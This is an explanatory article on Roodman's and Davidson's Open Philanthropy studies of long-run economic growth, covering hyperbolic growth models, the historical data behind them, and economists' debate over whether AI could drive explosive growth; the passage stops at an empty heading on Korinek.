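# Open Philanthropy's growth models: Roodman on the human trajectory and Davidson on explosive growth and AI takeoff

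## Before 2020: the idea that growth accelerates

Between 2020 and 2023 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published three studies of whether economic growth could speed up enormously and whether artificial intelligence could be the cause. David Roodman wrote the first and Tom Davidson the other two. The studies focus on gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Both writers started from an observation much older than modern AI, that over thousands of years the human population and economy grew faster as they became larger.

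In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. Population was then doubling about every 30 years. On their curve, as Shendruk recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025, and population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

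That Friday has now passed, and the world has about 8.2 billion people. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) says that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Newer United Nations estimates, charted by Our World in Data, put the peak at 2.3% in 1963 and the present rate at 0.9%. The forecast fails even allowing for its margin of error, because the curve requires growth of about 18% a year five and a half years before population becomes infinite.

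Still, the curve stayed close to the real population until the 1990s. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", although the growth rate had been falling for about two decades. A population responds slowly to a change in its growth rate, so the curve could keep matching the number of people after the growth rate had stopped rising. Von Foerster may not have minded that the curve eventually failed. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads von Foerster's article as tongue-in-cheek and thinks he expected some social or biological regulator to hold numbers down. As it turned out, parents chose to have fewer children as they grew richer.

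### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant, so each doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Von Foerster's curve shows hyperbolic growth, the form of superexponential growth that follows a power law and reaches infinity at a finite date.

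Suppose a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, and that it takes 20 years to double from one million to two million. Its growth rate is then twice as high, so the next doubling takes 10 years, and the ones after that take 5 years and 2.5 years. The total, 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, stays below 40 years however many doublings are added, so the population passes every finite number before year 40. With exponential growth and the same first doubling, it would reach four million in year 40.

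Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the general rule as

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is size, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. When *B* is zero, growth is exponential. When *B* is 1, the rule gives the example above, and von Foerster's estimate was almost exactly 1. Any *B* above zero leads to infinity at a finite date, with each doubling taking 1/2^*B* times as long as the one before. Superexponential growth does not have to end this way. The demographer Ronald Lee published a model in 1988 in which population and technology can grow ever faster and yet remain finite at every date.

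Populations can grow exponentially without interacting. Two villages that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% taken together, even if they have no contact. But if the growth rate rises with population size, people must be affecting one another. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that they do so by communicating, which lets them copy each other's innovations and work together against a hostile environment. Economists later made this idea more precise.

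### Solow's steady growth, and what ideas do to it

In an economist's growth model, one equation gives output as a function of inputs, usually labour, capital (machines and buildings) and technology, which here means know-how. The other equations give the change in each input over time. An input is exogenous if the modeller sets its growth from outside the model. It is accumulable if its stock rises when output rises, as the stock of machines does when a richer society builds more of them.

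In Robert Solow's model, from the 1950s, capital accumulates through investment, while the growth of labour and technology is set outside the model. Society invests a fixed share of its output in new capital, and some of the old capital wears out each year. Extra machines for the same workers add less and less output, so capital and output eventually grow at the same rate. If labour and technology each grow by 1% a year and capital has a weight of one third in production, output growth *g* must equal 1% from technology, plus a third of *g* from capital, plus two thirds of 1% from labour. Output therefore grows by 2.5% a year indefinitely. Saving more makes the economy larger but does not change this long-run growth rate.

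Growth in Solow's model is steady because he assumed it would be. The assumption was reasonable for the period he wanted to explain, since output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. It also prevented output in the model from becoming infinite in a finite time. Solow joked that a quantity might eventually exceed any bound, but that exceeding any stated bound "before Christmas" was another matter.

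The weak point is technology. Richer societies spend more on research, so they should be able to accumulate technology too, and around 1990 Paul Romer and others built models in which they could. Unlike machines, ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not deprive anyone else of it. Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI points out in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that a hundred people need a hundred computers, but any number of people can use the chain rule in calculus. So if the world doubled its workers and machines, output would roughly double with no new ideas. If it also improved its ideas, output would more than double. Economists use the term increasing returns when doubling all the inputs, here workers, machines and ideas, more than doubles output.

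Roodman gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is then four times as large, so each input triples from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. After another generation, output reaches 1,764. If technology stays at one unit, output instead grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

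Roodman found that when every input can accumulate, the model economy essentially never grows steadily, but either explodes or decays. This result requires every input, including population, to grow in response to output. Whether population did so has to be checked against the historical record.

### Kremer's smooth acceleration

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) argued that for most of history they did. His simplest model makes two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever income rose above subsistence, population grew until income fell back, so technology determined how many people the land could support. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that inventions spread, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Because population growth follows technology growth, the growth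 rate of population is also proportional to population, as in the 20-10-5 case.

Kremer's data, which go back a million years, have roughly this shape. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2% a year. He accounted for the later decline in growth by letting fertility fall at high incomes. He also considered the possibility that ideas get harder to find. Even in an extreme version, where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population growth rises with about the two-thirds power of population.

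Many things besides population changed over those millennia, so Kremer looked for places that had been cut off from one another. Around 10,000 BCE the melting ice caps flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. Nobody knows how many people lived in each region then, so Kremer used land area as a stand-in, assuming that all five began with similar technology and population density. By 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, and then by the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island the last inhabitants had died out some 4,000 years after the sea rose. Chance alone would produce this order one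 time in 24 for the four inhabited regions, and one time in 120 for all five.

Five regions is a small sample, and land area could have helped in other ways, since a bigger continent also has more plants and animals to domesticate. The ranking is decent evidence that more people have more ideas, but much weaker evidence that growth accelerated smoothly, because rare leaps could have produced the same ranking if they happened more often where there were more people.

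### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised until 2000, did read history as a series of leaps. In his account the economy spends long periods in a growth mode with a constant growth rate. A faster mode starts small inside the old economy, overtakes it, and carries the whole to a higher steady rate. Each such transition is a step change, a single lasting jump between steady growth rates. Hanson fitted two versions to estimates of world output over two million years:

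| Mode | Doubling time, preferred fit | Dominant from | Doubling time, alternative fit | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | none | none | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

The alternative fit is a sum of four exponential curves. It requires a 58-year mode that Hanson found hard to interpret, and he preferred a version in which modes can blend quickly or slowly. In that version, farming displaces hunting abruptly, as one might expect since the two compete for land and labour, while industry takes over gradually.

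Each growth mode in the preferred fit is more than a hundred times faster than the last. If the next transition resembles the earlier ones, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks afterward. Hanson wrote in the abstract of the final version that the past "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century.

Hanson's curves fit the data much more closely than the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The average error was 1.7% for his preferred version and 10% for the hyperbola. But his curves have eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has three, so the closer fit is not very surprising. The preferred version has also predicted recent growth poorly. It implies growth of about 5.5% a year at the 2020 crossover, on the way to more than 11%, but world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, an average of about 3.7% a year.

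The historical record probably cannot decide between the two readings. Kremer and Hanson both relied heavily on the same rough estimates of ancient population. Kremer tested for a break at the industrial revolution and found none in his full data, but he could find one when he left out the years after 1960. In a comment on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman granted that with data this bad, "fancy math" might offer no more insight than verbal debate.

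The choice matters for predicting future growth, however. On Kremer's reading, acceleration ended when extra output stopped producing extra people. It could resume if extra output produced more of something else that has ideas, and Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, proposed that advanced AI would be such a thing. If the industrial revolution was instead a one-off change, such as a switch to production that needs little land, it gives much less reason to expect another acceleration. Hanson did expect one, mainly because of the pattern of earlier jumps, and thought it would come with little warning. In his illustration, a new mode of growth raises the growth rate by a barely noticeable 6% in 2041, say from 3% to 3.2%, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

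### Why a funder wanted to know

Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to care about this: risks from advanced AI were one of its causes, and the case for spending on them depended on how large the effects of AI would be and how soon they would come. Its other causes included pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare. It had worked mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025, it put the total it had directed since 2014 at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

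Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Roodman and Davidson, had drafted a forecast of "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that drives GWP growth to around 20–30% a year. She put its probability at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. To Davidson, these probabilities seemed intuitively very high for such an extraordinary claim. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. If economists had strong grounds for expecting that to continue until 2100, they could rule out transformative AI this century without knowing anything about computers. Open Philanthropy wanted to find out whether they had such grounds.

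## 2020: Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Current trends suggest that world economic growth will slow this century. Population growth is falling, and poor countries will grow more slowly as they catch up with rich ones, so growth in gross world product (GWP) should settle at 2.5% a year or less. In June 2020, Roodman checked this expectation against what he called an outside view, a forecast based on how growth has changed over thousands of years.

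### The data

Roodman's main series has 36 data points. It starts in 10,000 BCE with an estimated 4 million people, each producing $400 a year in 1990 dollars, which is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Gross world product (GWP) was therefore $1.6 billion. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as large.

The early values are estimates. The population figures before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Scholars base such figures on evidence like ancient censuses and the number of people that a given kind of farming can feed. Maddison gives world income figures for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 on. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death, because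 income in his series falls between 1300 and 1400, while historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague.

Roodman assumed a margin of error of 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in the year 1, 25% in 1700 and 1% in 2000, and gave the oldest points about a third of the weight of modern ones. In his preferred version he left out everything before 10,000 BCE, because those figures are even more speculative and because language, which lets ideas spread quickly, evolved only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. After 1950 he mostly used one figure per decade so that short-term fluctuations would not distort the long-run pattern.

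### The equation

The rule that the growth rate equals *s* × *y*^*B* produces a smooth curve. But history includes plagues and wars, and a shock in one century changes the base from which the next century grows. Roodman therefore added a term for wear and loss and a term for random shocks:

d*Y* = (*s* × *Y*^(1+*B*) + *δ* × *Y*) d*t* + *σ* × *Y*^(1+*B*/2) d*W*

Here d*Y* is the change in GWP over an instant d*t*. The constant *s* measures how productively society reinvests its output, and *δ* is negative if knowledge and equipment decay. d*W* is a tiny random step, as likely to go up as down, and *σ* sets the typical size of these steps.

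Roodman chose the power 1 + *B*/2 for convenience. With this choice, *X* = *Y*^(−*B*) follows a random process that financial economists already use, and a known formula gives the probability of each value of *X* at any later date. *X* falls to zero when GWP goes to infinity, so the chance of infinite output is the chance that *X* hits zero. But *B* also affects the size of the shocks, so the model may misstate how random history was.

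Roodman fitted the equation by maximum likelihood. For any choice of *s*, *B*, *δ* and *σ*, the formula gives the probability of each data point given the one before it, and he chose the values that make the whole series most probable. The method can handle the uneven gaps in the data, where the first two points are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. The estimate of *B* was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of GWP therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, an increase of nearly half.

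### The path to infinity

Without shocks and decay, the equation gives a power law in the time remaining before output becomes infinite. Roodman drew this curve with 2047 as the end date. On it, GWP reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level. At the start of 2046, with one year left, it reaches $30.7 quadrillion, and eleven months later it reaches $1.9 quintillion.

Each tenfold cut in the remaining time multiplies output by about 61. Since 61 is roughly 10^1.79, GWP is proportional to 1/(years left)^1.79, and its growth rate is 1.79 divided by the years left. The curve gives a growth rate of 6.4% for 2019, with 28 years left, and 8.5% for 2026. GWP actually grew by 2.9% in 2019, according to Roodman's data.

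When Roodman put the shocks back and started from the GWP of 2019, the median year in which output became infinite, which he calls an explosion, was 2047. The 95% margin on that median is 16 years either way. If the equation is right and stays right, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Davidson later used the same model to estimate the first year in which GWP grows by 30%. His median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

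The median date depends on the data used. Using annual figures after 1950 moves it to 2073. Extending the series back to a million BCE gives 2060 with annual figures and 2041 with figures for every ten years. Raising or lowering all the ancient values together, in line with their margins of error, has a smaller effect, giving 2043 or 2050.

A more worrying sign is that the median explosion year was 2031 when Roodman stopped the series in 2000, so another 19 years of data pushed it back by 16 years. The version of the paper he posted to a preprint server in May 2026 still uses data only up to 2019.

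### Testing the model on later history

Roodman also simulated 10,000 alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. The timing of explosive growth varies enormously. In a smaller batch of 20 simulations, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit, but he had chosen the parameters to match the same data.

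In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, then simulated growth to 1820 many times. Actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data. If the equation were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and none would help predict the next. But 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for 1870 and 1913 included the fast growth before them. The four percentiles since 1990 were all low.

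Three high values in a row are harder to attribute to luck than one, and they suggest a lasting change in the 19th century. A smooth trend with independent shocks does not allow for such a change. In a later comment, Roodman accepted that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic" and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

Roodman's formal statistical test compared his model with exponential growth at one constant rate since 10,000 BCE. The test decisively rejects a constant rate, but neither Hanson nor most economic historians propose one for that whole period. Roodman never fitted a model in which growth moved in step changes, so the test does not establish that it did.

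### Did growth accelerate before the industrial revolution?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* discusses the more serious alternative, that growth was slow until a one-off transition in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Both accounts are consistent with growth being faster now than in 1500, but under hyperbolic growth, it should already have been speeding up in earlier periods.

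Garfinkel fitted the rule growth rate = *a* × *P*^*b*, where *P* is population and *b* corresponds to Roodman's *B*. He started with estimates from 10,000 BCE and added later ones one at a time. The exponent was not significantly above zero until he reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent rose above zero, but mostly because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

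He also showed why a positive exponent for the whole record proves little. If an imaginary population doesn't grow before 1700 and grows 2% a year afterwards, the same method gives a positive exponent, even though the growth rate changed only once.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether the exponent equals 1, Kremer's value, when any exponent above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel agreed that whether the exponent exceeds zero was the more important question. His interval excludes 1 but includes zero, and it ends just short of the 0.56 that Roodman had estimated for population over the whole period. So the figures before 1700 are compatible with both steady growth and fairly strong acceleration.

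The population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE may deserve even less trust than that. Roodman and Kremer both took theirs from McEvedy and Jones, and as far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Changing one of these guesses can remove the early acceleration. In Roodman's data, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500. Growth therefore averages 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.064% from then to 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times as large, or 252 million, growth instead slows slightly, from 0.041% to 0.037%. An error of this size is well within the 75% margin for that date. Roodman's check on the ancient data doesn't address this problem, because it moved all the early figures in the same direction.

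The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's essay, but accepted that the data from the year 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. He thought this removed only one piece of evidence, because growth was still much faster after 1500 than over the previous ten thousand years, and it sped up over several centuries instead of jumping. He also argued that a model with few parameters deserves more initial credence than a chain of separate exponentials.

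Garfinkel answered that a transition that lasted several centuries and reached countries at different times would also look gradual in world totals. Potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost in the same period, which makes it harder to infer a general law from the data.

Garfinkel's case for a transition relied more on history than on statistics. The key inventions came overwhelmingly from Britain, while China had around 30 times as many people and is thought to have made little technical progress at the time. This is hard to explain with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. Garfinkel also thought that dependence on plants for food, fuel and animal power had loosely limited the size of economies until they turned to fossil fuels. Christiano regarded the difference between Britain and China as noise. In a model where takeoff can easily come 500 years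 early or late, it matters little which region industrialises first.

The economic historian Anton Howes added that total output can hide progress. In 1300, an astonishing improvement in manufacturing would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Archaeology may eventually help. Studies that count radiocarbon-dated remains often show a region's population surging and then levelling off, more like a step than a smooth curve. But Garfinkel had only read these patterns off published graphs, and gave about a one in three chance that such data are almost useless for answering the question.

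Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, followed this exchange and still wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that the historical data are a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. That seems right for the record as a whole, but the data from before 1500 support little more than "ambiguous."

### Hanson's modes re-examined

Roodman also found problems with the ancient data behind Hanson's growth modes. For 1 million to 500,000 BCE, Hanson preferred an estimate of half a million people, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Weiss had multiplied the world's inhabited area by a population density. When Roodman redid the multiplication with the paper's own numbers, he got 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

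Hanson's figures for output came mainly from the economist Brad De Long, who had noticed that income and population growth rose together between the early 19th century and the Second World War. De Long used this link to estimate incomes back to a million BCE. Roodman thought this was unreliable, because De Long had observed the link while people were escaping the Malthusian limits that had held for most of earlier history.

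Roodman objected on theoretical grounds that Hanson's model adds together exponential curves that all begin two million years ago. Taken literally, the model implies that the industrial economy already existed among our ape-like ancestors but was too small to notice. The model also makes growth depend on the date, with no account of how the current state of the economy produces the next growth mode.

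Even so, Roodman did not think that growth modes lead to a less dramatic forecast. If the economy came to double every few days, the next mode could arrive within days and double output in seconds, so a series of growth modes can also approach a singularity. Garfinkel thought the choice of model made some difference. Given two past jumps in growth, he put the probability of at least one more above 50%, but below the near-certainty implied by the hyperbolic curve. Two jumps are very little evidence for a probability, and they give almost no guide to when the next would come.

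### Several inputs, and collapse

Economic theory may help if the historical evidence is inconclusive. Roodman built a fuller version of his example in which output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and then 1,764. This version connects the single equation for GWP to standard growth models. When several inputs increase one another and grow toward infinity, they all reach it at the same time, and each comes to follow its own power law. The GWP equation is therefore a simplified growth model and not just a convenient curve.

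In the fuller version, the economy starts with plenty of people but little technology, capital or skill. It invests 25% of output in capital and 2.5% in technology. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of technology cuts the progress from a given research budget by about 30%. Roodman simulated this economy in ten-minute steps. Population falls at first because the economy cannot support so many people. Output hardly changes for centuries, then climbs and goes to infinity around 1800. The result is so sensitive to the starting values that the economy explodes if it begins with 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills but decays forever if it begins with 0.03107.

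In this model, diminishing returns to research would prevent explosion only if doubling technology cut the return on research spending by a factor of 512 or more. Roodman estimated a factor of about eight from American data for 1930 to 2015. The 512 threshold assumes that population still grows in response to output, which it no longer does in rich countries.

He then let natural resources vary, which he had previously held fixed. They grow by 0.1% a year, as sunlight renews the biosphere, and production uses them up. At first their slow growth helps, and takeoff comes about a thousand years sooner. But as output soars, it depletes resources much faster than they recover, and output then falls to almost nothing. Roodman hoped that this was unrealistic, since people in the simulation never change their behaviour as the damage mounts. The simulation shows that a model can match the acceleration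 of the past without ending in infinite output.

### What Roodman took infinity to mean

Roodman took the model's infinite output as a sign that the model had moved beyond the conditions in which it works, not as a forecast. New ideas take time to spread, which rules out infinite output, though not an enormous increase. Production also needs energy, and the flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior is limited.

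Roodman still considered growth unstable. If the economy grows faster as it gets larger, small differences build on themselves, and output may shoot up, crash, or do one and then the other. He thought that if the long-run pattern continued, there would be another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI. But he accepted that the past 50 years of slower growth could be either a pause in that pattern or its end.

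In his comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman argued that even a little confidence in the model should affect a forecast. Under the model, average output across possible futures is infinite, so a forecast of stagnation that gives the model any weight also has an infinite average. The argument is weaker than it sounds because it depends on an infinity that Roodman had told readers not to take literally. Someone who gives the model a 5% chance of being right about this century should add only about five percentage points to the chance of an explosion. That could still matter to a funder concerned with extreme risks.

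## 2021: Davidson's report on explosive growth and the economists' replies

Roodman thought AI was the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but his equation doesn't include AI. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) looked for a mechanism through which AI could cause one. He defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, which doubles the economy in under three years, and asked how likely it was by 2100.

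Most experts thought explosive growth very unlikely. In a survey published in 2018, their average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and none saw more than a 10% chance that it would average above 6%. But the organisers had shown them growth data only from 1900 on and had not asked about AI. The experts also rated their expertise on the question at just six out of ten.

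### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson's argument starts from the loop in Kremer's model, in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. From about 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer and better educated without increasing their number, so population was no longer "accumulable", meaning that it no longer grew as output grew.

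Roodman's model assumes that population still responds to output. Davidson thought this was no longer true, so nobody should use the model to predict growth under present conditions. He also thought that the slow growth since 1900 does not refute the theory behind the model, because the theory predicts acceleration only while population responds to output.

Davidson favoured semi-endogenous growth models, in which research drives technology but ideas get harder to find, to explain the steady growth since then. Over the past 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person has grown at a roughly constant rate. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and so will incomes. Davidson thought slowing growth was the most likely future without major progress in AI.

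A rival explanation is that ideas may have become so much harder to find in the 20th century that growth would have stopped accelerating even if families had stayed large. Davidson tested this in several growth models. Growth still accelerated under the decline in research productivity that economists have measured, as long as population responded to output. Once population stopped responding, the acceleration ended even if research stayed much more productive. He still considered the cause uncertain.

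### How AI could restart it

Davidson illustrates the role of AI with laptops. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who need them most would raise world output. After ten billion, another billion would achieve very little, because there would be nobody to use them. But if society could also build AI systems that do anything a person can do with a laptop, it would not run out of users. Society could again use its output to add workers, and those workers could come up with ideas.

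These ideas would still get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show in a simple model when growth can accelerate anyway. AI does all the work, so output *Y* depends only on technology *A* and on capital *K*, which includes the AI systems:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *I* is the research budget, *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much a larger budget speeds up research. Growth accelerates if *λ*/*φ* + *β* is greater than 1.

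The ratio *λ*/*φ* is the number of doublings of technology that one doubling of the research budget eventually produces. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 from American data. If twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, *β* is 1. Doubling both capital and the research budget then gives 1.32 doublings of output, or about 2.5 times as much. Society can reinvest the extra output and more than double its inputs in the next round.

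In an economy that needs human workers, *β* is only capital's weight in production. If that is one third, as in the earlier example of Solow's model, the sum is 0.65. Doubling the inputs then produces less than double the output, and the process fades unless the population grows. In an automated economy, scarce land could keep *β* below 1, but growth would still accelerate if *β* were above 0.68.

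Explosive growth may not require AI that replaces every worker perfectly. In many models, the condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, rises above 1. Enough capital, perhaps a very large amount, can then replace any given worker. Below 1, the number of workers limits output however many machines there are. Davidson concluded that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across production, research and the adoption of new technology. Automating a fixed set of tasks would raise growth only temporarily.

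Cheap AI workers might be enough to cause explosive growth even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second on one estimate. At 2023 prices, the hardware and electricity for one worker cost about $15,000, and an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year. But if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is ten times as high and explosive growth becomes unlikely at those prices. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

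### The growth multiplier model

Davidson also adjusted Roodman's forecast for a simpler problem. Roodman's model gives a median growth rate of 7.1% for 2019, but GWP had grown by about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades. The model treats shocks as independent, so a slow period has no lasting effect on growth, and the forecast jumps straight back towards the curve.

The growth multiplier model, in an appendix to Davidson's report, starts from the actual growth rate. Davidson divided history into periods in which GWP grew by a factor of 1.6, then divided each period's growth rate by the previous period's to get a multiplier. If growth rose from 2% to 3%, the multiplier is 1.5. To project growth forward, the model picks one of these multipliers at random, applies it to the latest growth rate, and repeats this each time GWP has grown by another factor of 1.6. It is more likely to pick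 recent multipliers. One from 1820 has about half the weight of one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE has about a quarter.

In the past, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. If that happened every time from now on, growth would go from 3.5% to 4.9%, then 6.9%, and would pass 30% after seven doublings, or about 65 years. With the random draws, the median date for explosive growth is 2093, compared with 2043 in Roodman's model. About 40 years of the delay come from starting at the actual growth rate, and about 10 come from giving less weight to old data. The model still gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, and a 15% chance that it never happens.

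Davidson did not take the exact figures seriously. He thought his model gave slow periods too much weight and Roodman's gave them too little. A bigger problem is that many of the multipliers come from centuries when population still responded to output. By Davidson's own argument, that pattern can return only if something like AI replaces workers, and the model does not estimate when that will happen.

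### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson gave two probabilities of explosive growth this century. In the main text, he gave more than 10%, a minimum that he considered robust. He based it on a chance of over 30% that advanced enough AI arrives in time and a chance of over one third that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix, he gave his best guess of about 30%.

Davidson reached his best guess by multiplying three probabilities. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 there would be a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top human professional can do remotely. He gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would stop it. The product is 27%, and other possible causes of explosive growth, such as computer emulations of human brains, bring the total close to 30%. His figure conditional on advanced AI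 is 60%, though Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as the conditional figure.

Davidson wrote that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth at 15% or 60%. He also gave about a 40% probability to growth in income per person falling below 1.5% a year, so his best guess made stagnation more likely than explosive growth. The weakest input is probably the 75%, since he had done very little research on bottlenecks. Several of the economists who reviewed the report focused on bottlenecks.

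### Jones and Vollrath on bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, who had written about AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. Benjamin Jones replied that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. History reliably shows only a rise of about three percentage points.

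Davidson answered with two imaginary economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so it could reach 3%. The other says that growth has only ever risen by 0.3 points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd. The second economist sounds sensible but turns out to be wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth merely because it is unprecedented. It is weaker as evidence that such growth will happen, because Davidson chose a date just before a large acceleration. An economist who used the same argument in 1900 would have said that growth could accelerate again, and it has not yet done so.

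Jones mainly objected that the economy depends increasingly on the things technology fails to improve. In 2018, one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Yet farming's share of American GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of percent, because its products became so cheap. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year without speeding up the whole economy. Self-driving cars would save labour, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Research has bottlenecks too. If testing an AI's theory required a bigger particle collider, people would have to build one first.

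Davidson replied that output could rise a long way before such limits mattered. AI could provide expert medicine, law and teaching without much new infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, GWP per person would rise about a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30% growth. Jones objected that this would require poor countries to catch up with rich ones, which corruption, conflict and weak property rights often prevent. Davidson thought a large supply of skilled AI labour would at least help.

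Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much partial automation would raise output. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using what he understood to be a standard value for how well tasks substitute for one another, got a fourfold increase in output. A fourfold increase amounts to only about five years of growth at 30% a year, and sustaining that rate for longer would require AI to keep automating the remaining tasks.

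Dietrich Vollrath, another economist who reviewed the report, explained the problem in terms of what people buy. Suppose productivity doubles every year for one product and never improves for another, and people want some of both. The first product becomes very cheap, and people spend a shrinking share of their income on it. Because overall productivity growth is an average weighted by spending, it falls towards zero. In general, it moves towards the rate of the slowest-improving product. In a later commentary, Vollrath added that people may use better technology to save resources. If AI made farmland ten times as productive, farmers could grow the same amount of food on a tenth of the land. That would be excellent for the environment but would not increase agricultural output.

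Davidson's reply to Jones also applies here. As some services became cheap, AI researchers could turn to things people still valued highly, such as much longer lives, and AI could direct robots to do physical work. The bottleneck argument is strong if AI leaves a large part of the economy unimproved, but much weaker if AI can do everything. Jones accepted that automating everything could in theory change the path of growth, but he doubted that it would happen and thought many tasks would not benefit much from more machines.

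### Korinek on what GDP measures

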